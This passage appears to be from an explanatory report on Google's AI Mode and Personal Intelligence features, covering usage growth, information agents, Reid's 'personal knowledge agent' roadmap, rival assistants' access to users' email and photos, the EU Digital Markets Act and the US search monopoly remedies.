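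The first figure comes from Search Engine Journal, the next two from Pichai's *I/O 2026* and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (both 2026), and the last from Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. The October 2025 and May 2026 figures don't show thirteenfold growth, because one counts daily users and the other monthly users. Someone who opens AI Mode once a month counts toward the monthly total but toward only one day's total.

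Growth in the number of queries is more informative. PPC Land reported in May that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Over four quarters, that would be a more than sixteenfold increase, though from a small base.

Some of these users may not have set out to use AI Mode. Since January, people have been able to move from an AI Overview into an AI Mode conversation by asking a follow-up question, and in July Pichai described the two as "one seamless Search experience". Google hasn't published how many people have connected an app, so it's hard to tell how many of the billion users who could try Personal Intelligence want it.

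Kanchwala reports that year-on-year query growth across Search as a whole was the highest in five years in the third quarter of 2026, and that Pichai credited AI features. This is a good sign for Google, but more queries don't always mean better answers, since a person who has to correct AI Mode twice sends three queries instead of one.

Growth in revenue from Search and related advertising slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter. That revenue still came to about $63.3 billion, half of the total for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google therefore has a lot to lose if people move to another company's assistant or if its own assistant leaves less room for ads.

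### Searches that keep running

Google's clearest step toward an assistant is the information agent, which it announced on May 19. The user describes something once, and the agent keeps watching for changes. Google says the agent's sources include blogs, news sites and social posts, along with live data on finance, shopping and sports. When the agent finds something relevant, it sends a written update with links. Users can run several agents at once.

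A user creates an information agent by adding "keep me updated" to a search in AI Mode, according to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026). Since 2003, Google Alerts has emailed people when new pages match their search terms. An information agent is supposed to understand more complicated requests and combine what it finds into one update.

9to5Google (2026) gives the example of asking for updates when "any of my favorite athletes" announce a sneaker collaboration. The request doesn't name the athletes, so Search has to identify them. If it gets the person's tastes wrong, the mistake could affect every update until the person notices. Announcements that the agent misses would also be hard to notice, because the feature is meant to let people stop checking for themselves.

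Information agents' main advantage over similar tools in the Gemini app is speed, according to 9to5Google. The app's scheduled actions run at most once a day and its Spark agent checks every 15 minutes, while information agents don't have to wait for a fixed time. That could matter for concert tickets, but probably not for news about a kitchen renovation.

Google first released the monitoring feature on June 12 to AI Ultra subscribers, who paid $99.99 or $199.99 a month. *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on September 28 that Google was making it available to everyone worldwide. Search will also suggest things to monitor, according to *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally* (Southern, 2026). This is a small change, but it means users don't have to think of what to monitor themselves.

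Google's November decision to tailor AI Overviews to a person's recent searches may affect more people, since AI Overviews had about two and a half times as many monthly users as AI Mode in May. The tailored answers still respond to a person's request, so the change makes Search more personal without making it act on its own.

The agents that do take action came from the Gemini app. Spark, which Google announced in May, runs on Google's servers and can keep working after the user closes their laptop. Another agent, Daily Brief, reads a person's inbox, calendar and tasks and sends a morning digest with suggested next steps.

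It's unclear how many people want this kind of help. Tech Brew wrote in May that agent adoption had been "shaky" and that getting agents to work took either technical knowledge or a lot of patience. In July, Pichai said users loved Spark and Daily Brief, but he gave no user numbers for either.

### Reid's roadmap for 2027

In October, Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, gave some employees a document describing where the product should go in 2027 and beyond. Business Insider obtained the document and reported on it in November. The document's central idea is a "personal knowledge agent" that knows a person's interests, circumstances, favorite creators and subscriptions, and can eventually act for them. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* that Google declined to comment.

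EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026) divides the agent's work into explaining subjects, weighing choices based on a person's situation, and carrying out tasks with permission. The document includes no launch date. In a separate email, Reid told staff that Search should move "from primarily finding to also doing".

According to the document, Google would need detailed personal data to do this: "We cannot build the most personal knowledge agent without knowing you extremely well." TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026) reports that Google wants to learn about people's ongoing projects and the outside apps they use. Google would also need models that are better at planning, and material it has struggled to get, such as textbooks and expert medical content.

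Some of the plan already exists in a simpler form:

| In the roadmap | Available in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Search knows a person's interests, projects and favorite sources | Search can use past activity and, with permission, Gmail, Photos, Calendar and Wallet |
| Search keeps people up to date without any work from them | Information agents send updates on subjects the person has chosen |
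| AI drives Discover, the feed in the Google app | Discover recommends articles and other content based on a person's interests |
| Search acts for people | Tasks, the new name for Spark, can send emails, call businesses and make purchases |

As for the last row, Google can already offer an agent that buys things, but the Personal Intelligence connection to Wallet is read-only, and Spark began as part of the Gemini app. Reid's plan would combine the personal knowledge and the actions in Search.

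Mistakes would do more harm if an agent could make bookings. If AI Mode finds the wrong hotel today, Maya gets a poor list of restaurants and can ignore it. An agent that made the same mistake could book her a table in Boston, and the restaurant could charge her for missing the reservation. Asking her to approve the booking would help, as long as the request showed the city clearly enough for her to catch the error.

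Google plans for Discover to let people follow what matters to them "even if no one has written about the topic before". AI could, for example, write a useful summary of a local team's season from match data. But for many subjects, someone first has to attend a meeting or interview a witness, and a model can't replace that reporting by knowing the reader better.

Google also hopes people will ask Search their "more personal questions about life", which is hard to reconcile with its current rule against unprompted assumptions about a user's health. A system with expert medical content and access to clinic appointments could answer health questions much better, but it would also have more chances to reveal a diagnosis to anyone using the phone.

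Reid seems aware that people may not welcome all this. In an email quoted in *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’* (McNeal, 2026), Reid acknowledges "shifting user sentiment" and "fatigue with low-quality content".

Search and the Gemini app are getting closer, though Reid has described them as products with different aims and PPC Land was unsure whether they would merge. In November, Google added a homepage sidebar that lets people resume AI Mode conversations, much as they would in a chatbot, and the company plans to share more of people's history between the two products. On the October earnings call, Pichai said agents would be "a unifying layer across our products".

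### Which other assistants can read a person's email?

Several rival assistants can read a person's email, including email that Google stores. OpenAI began letting paying ChatGPT users connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts in August 2025, five months before AI Mode could read Gmail. In September 2025, it released a preview of Pulse, which prepares a daily update from a person's chats and, if they allow it, their email and calendar.

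When Google launched Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, Microsoft's Copilot could already connect to Gmail and Google Drive, Fortune (2026) reported that day. Copilot also had long-term memory of its users and could book tickets and make reservations. Anthropic's Claude can connect to Gmail too, and Anthropic had just launched Claude Cowork, an agent that manages files for people without technical skills.

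Apple has taken longer to personalize Siri. In June 2024, it announced a version that would use the messages, emails, photos and appointments on a person's iPhone, and in March 2025 it postponed the release. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models, including those for a more personal Siri due that year. Google can therefore benefit even when someone prefers Siri to AI Mode, although Apple says the requests run on Apple's devices and private servers.

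| Assistant | Personal data it can use | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | Gmail, Google Photos, Calendar, Wallet and past searches | Off until connected; Google may use derived data for ads and training |
| ChatGPT | Past chats; Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts | Off until connected; Google restricts what OpenAI may do with the Google data |
| Copilot | Outlook and OneDrive; Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar | Off until connected; the same restrictions on Google data |
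| Claude | Files a person shares; Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive | Off until connected; the same restrictions on Google data |
| Siri, as Apple announced it | Messages, email, photos and appointments on the iPhone | Apple says its servers don't keep the data |

For hotel bookings and receipts, Google's advantage is mostly convenience. Maya could connect her Gmail to ChatGPT in a minute or two and ask the same question about dinner, but she would have to trust a second company with her inbox, which is a real drawback.

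Photos are different because, since March 31, 2025, Google has let outside apps read only the pictures they uploaded themselves or those a user selects for them. An outside assistant could look at ten holiday pictures that Maya picked, but couldn't search all 30,000 of her photos for evidence that her family likes ice cream. Google has a reasonable privacy argument for this rule, but the rule also protects Google Photos, one of the two apps that Personal Intelligence in Search started with.

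Past searches are also difficult to move. People can download their Google history, but few will upload it to another assistant every month. European law requires Google to let people transfer this data to other companies more easily, so a rival there could in principle receive someone's searches continuously.

Google bars outside apps that read Gmail from using the data for advertising or to train general-purpose AI models. The terms that apply to Search allow Google to use summaries and inferences from connected email for both. An app from an unknown developer deserves stricter rules than the company that runs the inbox, but that doesn't explain why only Google should be allowed to use information from email for advertising.

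Rivals have personal information that Google lacks. AI Mode can't read someone's iMessages or ChatGPT conversations, which may contain more about this weekend's plans than their email does, and Microsoft holds many people's work calendars. More data also doesn't guarantee better answers. In tests of similar systems, models often used personal details badly even when they had the right ones.

Google's reach may therefore matter more than its data. A rival has to persuade people to open a different app and connect their email to it, while Google can show an invitation to people already searching. Falling costs also help Google offer the feature free. In July, Pichai said AI Mode's answers cost less to produce than at any time since its launch.

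### Europe's rule on combining data

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts obligations on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services many businesses need to reach their customers. Alphabet has had to comply since March 2024. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its designated services with data from its other services unless it offers the user a specific choice and the user consents.

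Google Search is a designated service, but Gmail isn't, because the European Commission accepted in 2023 that it wasn't an important gateway between businesses and consumers. Google would still appear to need consent to connect Gmail to Search, because the article also covers data from a gatekeeper's other services.

Google asks before connecting Gmail, which meets the most obvious part of the requirement. A bigger problem is that the same permission also covers Maps and Shopping, which the Commission designated separately, so a regulator might not consider granting it a specific choice.

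After a person refuses or withdraws consent, a gatekeeper also can't ask again for the same purpose more than once in a year. That would limit invitations like the pop-ups Google showed AI Mode users in November.

People who refuse must still get a service of equal quality, except where the missing data directly makes it worse. For instance, if Maya hadn't connected Gmail, AI Mode could ask her for her hotel's address, but Google couldn't penalize her with a weaker model.

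The Commission has enforced Article 5(2) before. In April 2025, it fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay for Facebook and Instagram or accept personalized ads. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

In October 2023, Germany's competition authority accepted a commitment from Google to give users a choice before combining their data across services, including Gmail. In Germany, this closes much of the gap that Gmail's status under the EU law might otherwise have left.

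These rules may help explain why Google left much of Europe out when it expanded Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app. They can't be the whole explanation, because Google also left out the UK and Switzerland, where the EU act doesn't apply. The UK has its own rules for powerful technology companies, and its competition authority brought Google's search business, including AI Mode, under them in October 2025.

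The European Commission doesn't appear to have opened a case about Personal Intelligence, but in January 2026 it began two proceedings that could help competing assistants. One covers their access to the Android features that Google's own AI uses, and the other covers how Google shares search data with rivals, including whether chatbot companies qualify to receive it.

### The US search monopoly case

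In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google had paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine, which kept competitors from getting the users and data they needed to improve.

In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google can still pay to be the default, though a ruling that December limited such deals to one year. It also has to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use Search.

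The remedies would do little to limit Personal Intelligence. Google could still connect its own products for people who agree, and the data it has to share doesn't include anyone's inbox. A competitor could use the shared data to rank Denver's restaurants better, but it wouldn't learn that Maya is going to Denver.

AI Mode got access to Gmail more than four months after the September decision, so the court couldn't consider its effect. Mehta gave competition from AI companies as a reason for restraint, and that reasoning remains strong if those companies can match Google's assistant. If they can't because Google has years of people's photos and searches, the remedies address the problem as it was before Google's assistant could use that data.

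Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states in the case filed their own appeal in February. No action in the case appears to be about Personal Intelligence itself.

### Google's case and its critics' case

Google's strongest argument is that Maya shouldn't have to copy her hotel's address from one Google product into another. If she prefers ChatGPT, she can connect her inbox there. Google can also point out that companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft offered similar connections first, which suggests that Google isn't the only company able to build this kind of assistant.

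Critics can reply that the choice gets harder to reverse over time. According to the roadmap, "Search will get better the more you use it." In the monopoly case, the court found that Google's many users gave it data that improved its results for everyone, which attracted more users. A personal assistant adds a second effect, in which each person's history improves only their own answers. Someone who had spent two years correcting Google's assumptions about their diet, family and budget would have to start again with a competitor, even one with a better model.

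They can also question whose interests the assistant serves. Google makes most of its money from advertising, and since October it has allowed itself to use connected data for ads in Search. Maya can easily compare a dinner recommendation with other restaurants, but if Search starts choosing the restaurant, booking it and paying, she will have fewer chances to notice a cheaper one. OpenAI has also started putting ads in ChatGPT, so switching to a competitor wouldn't necessarily avoid this conflict.

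Google could weaken the competition argument considerably by letting people share their full photo library and search history with any assistant they choose, under the restrictions that already apply to Gmail. More companies would then hold very sensitive data, and some would protect it less well than Google. Regulators who want more competition among personal assistants will have to decide how much of that risk to accept.
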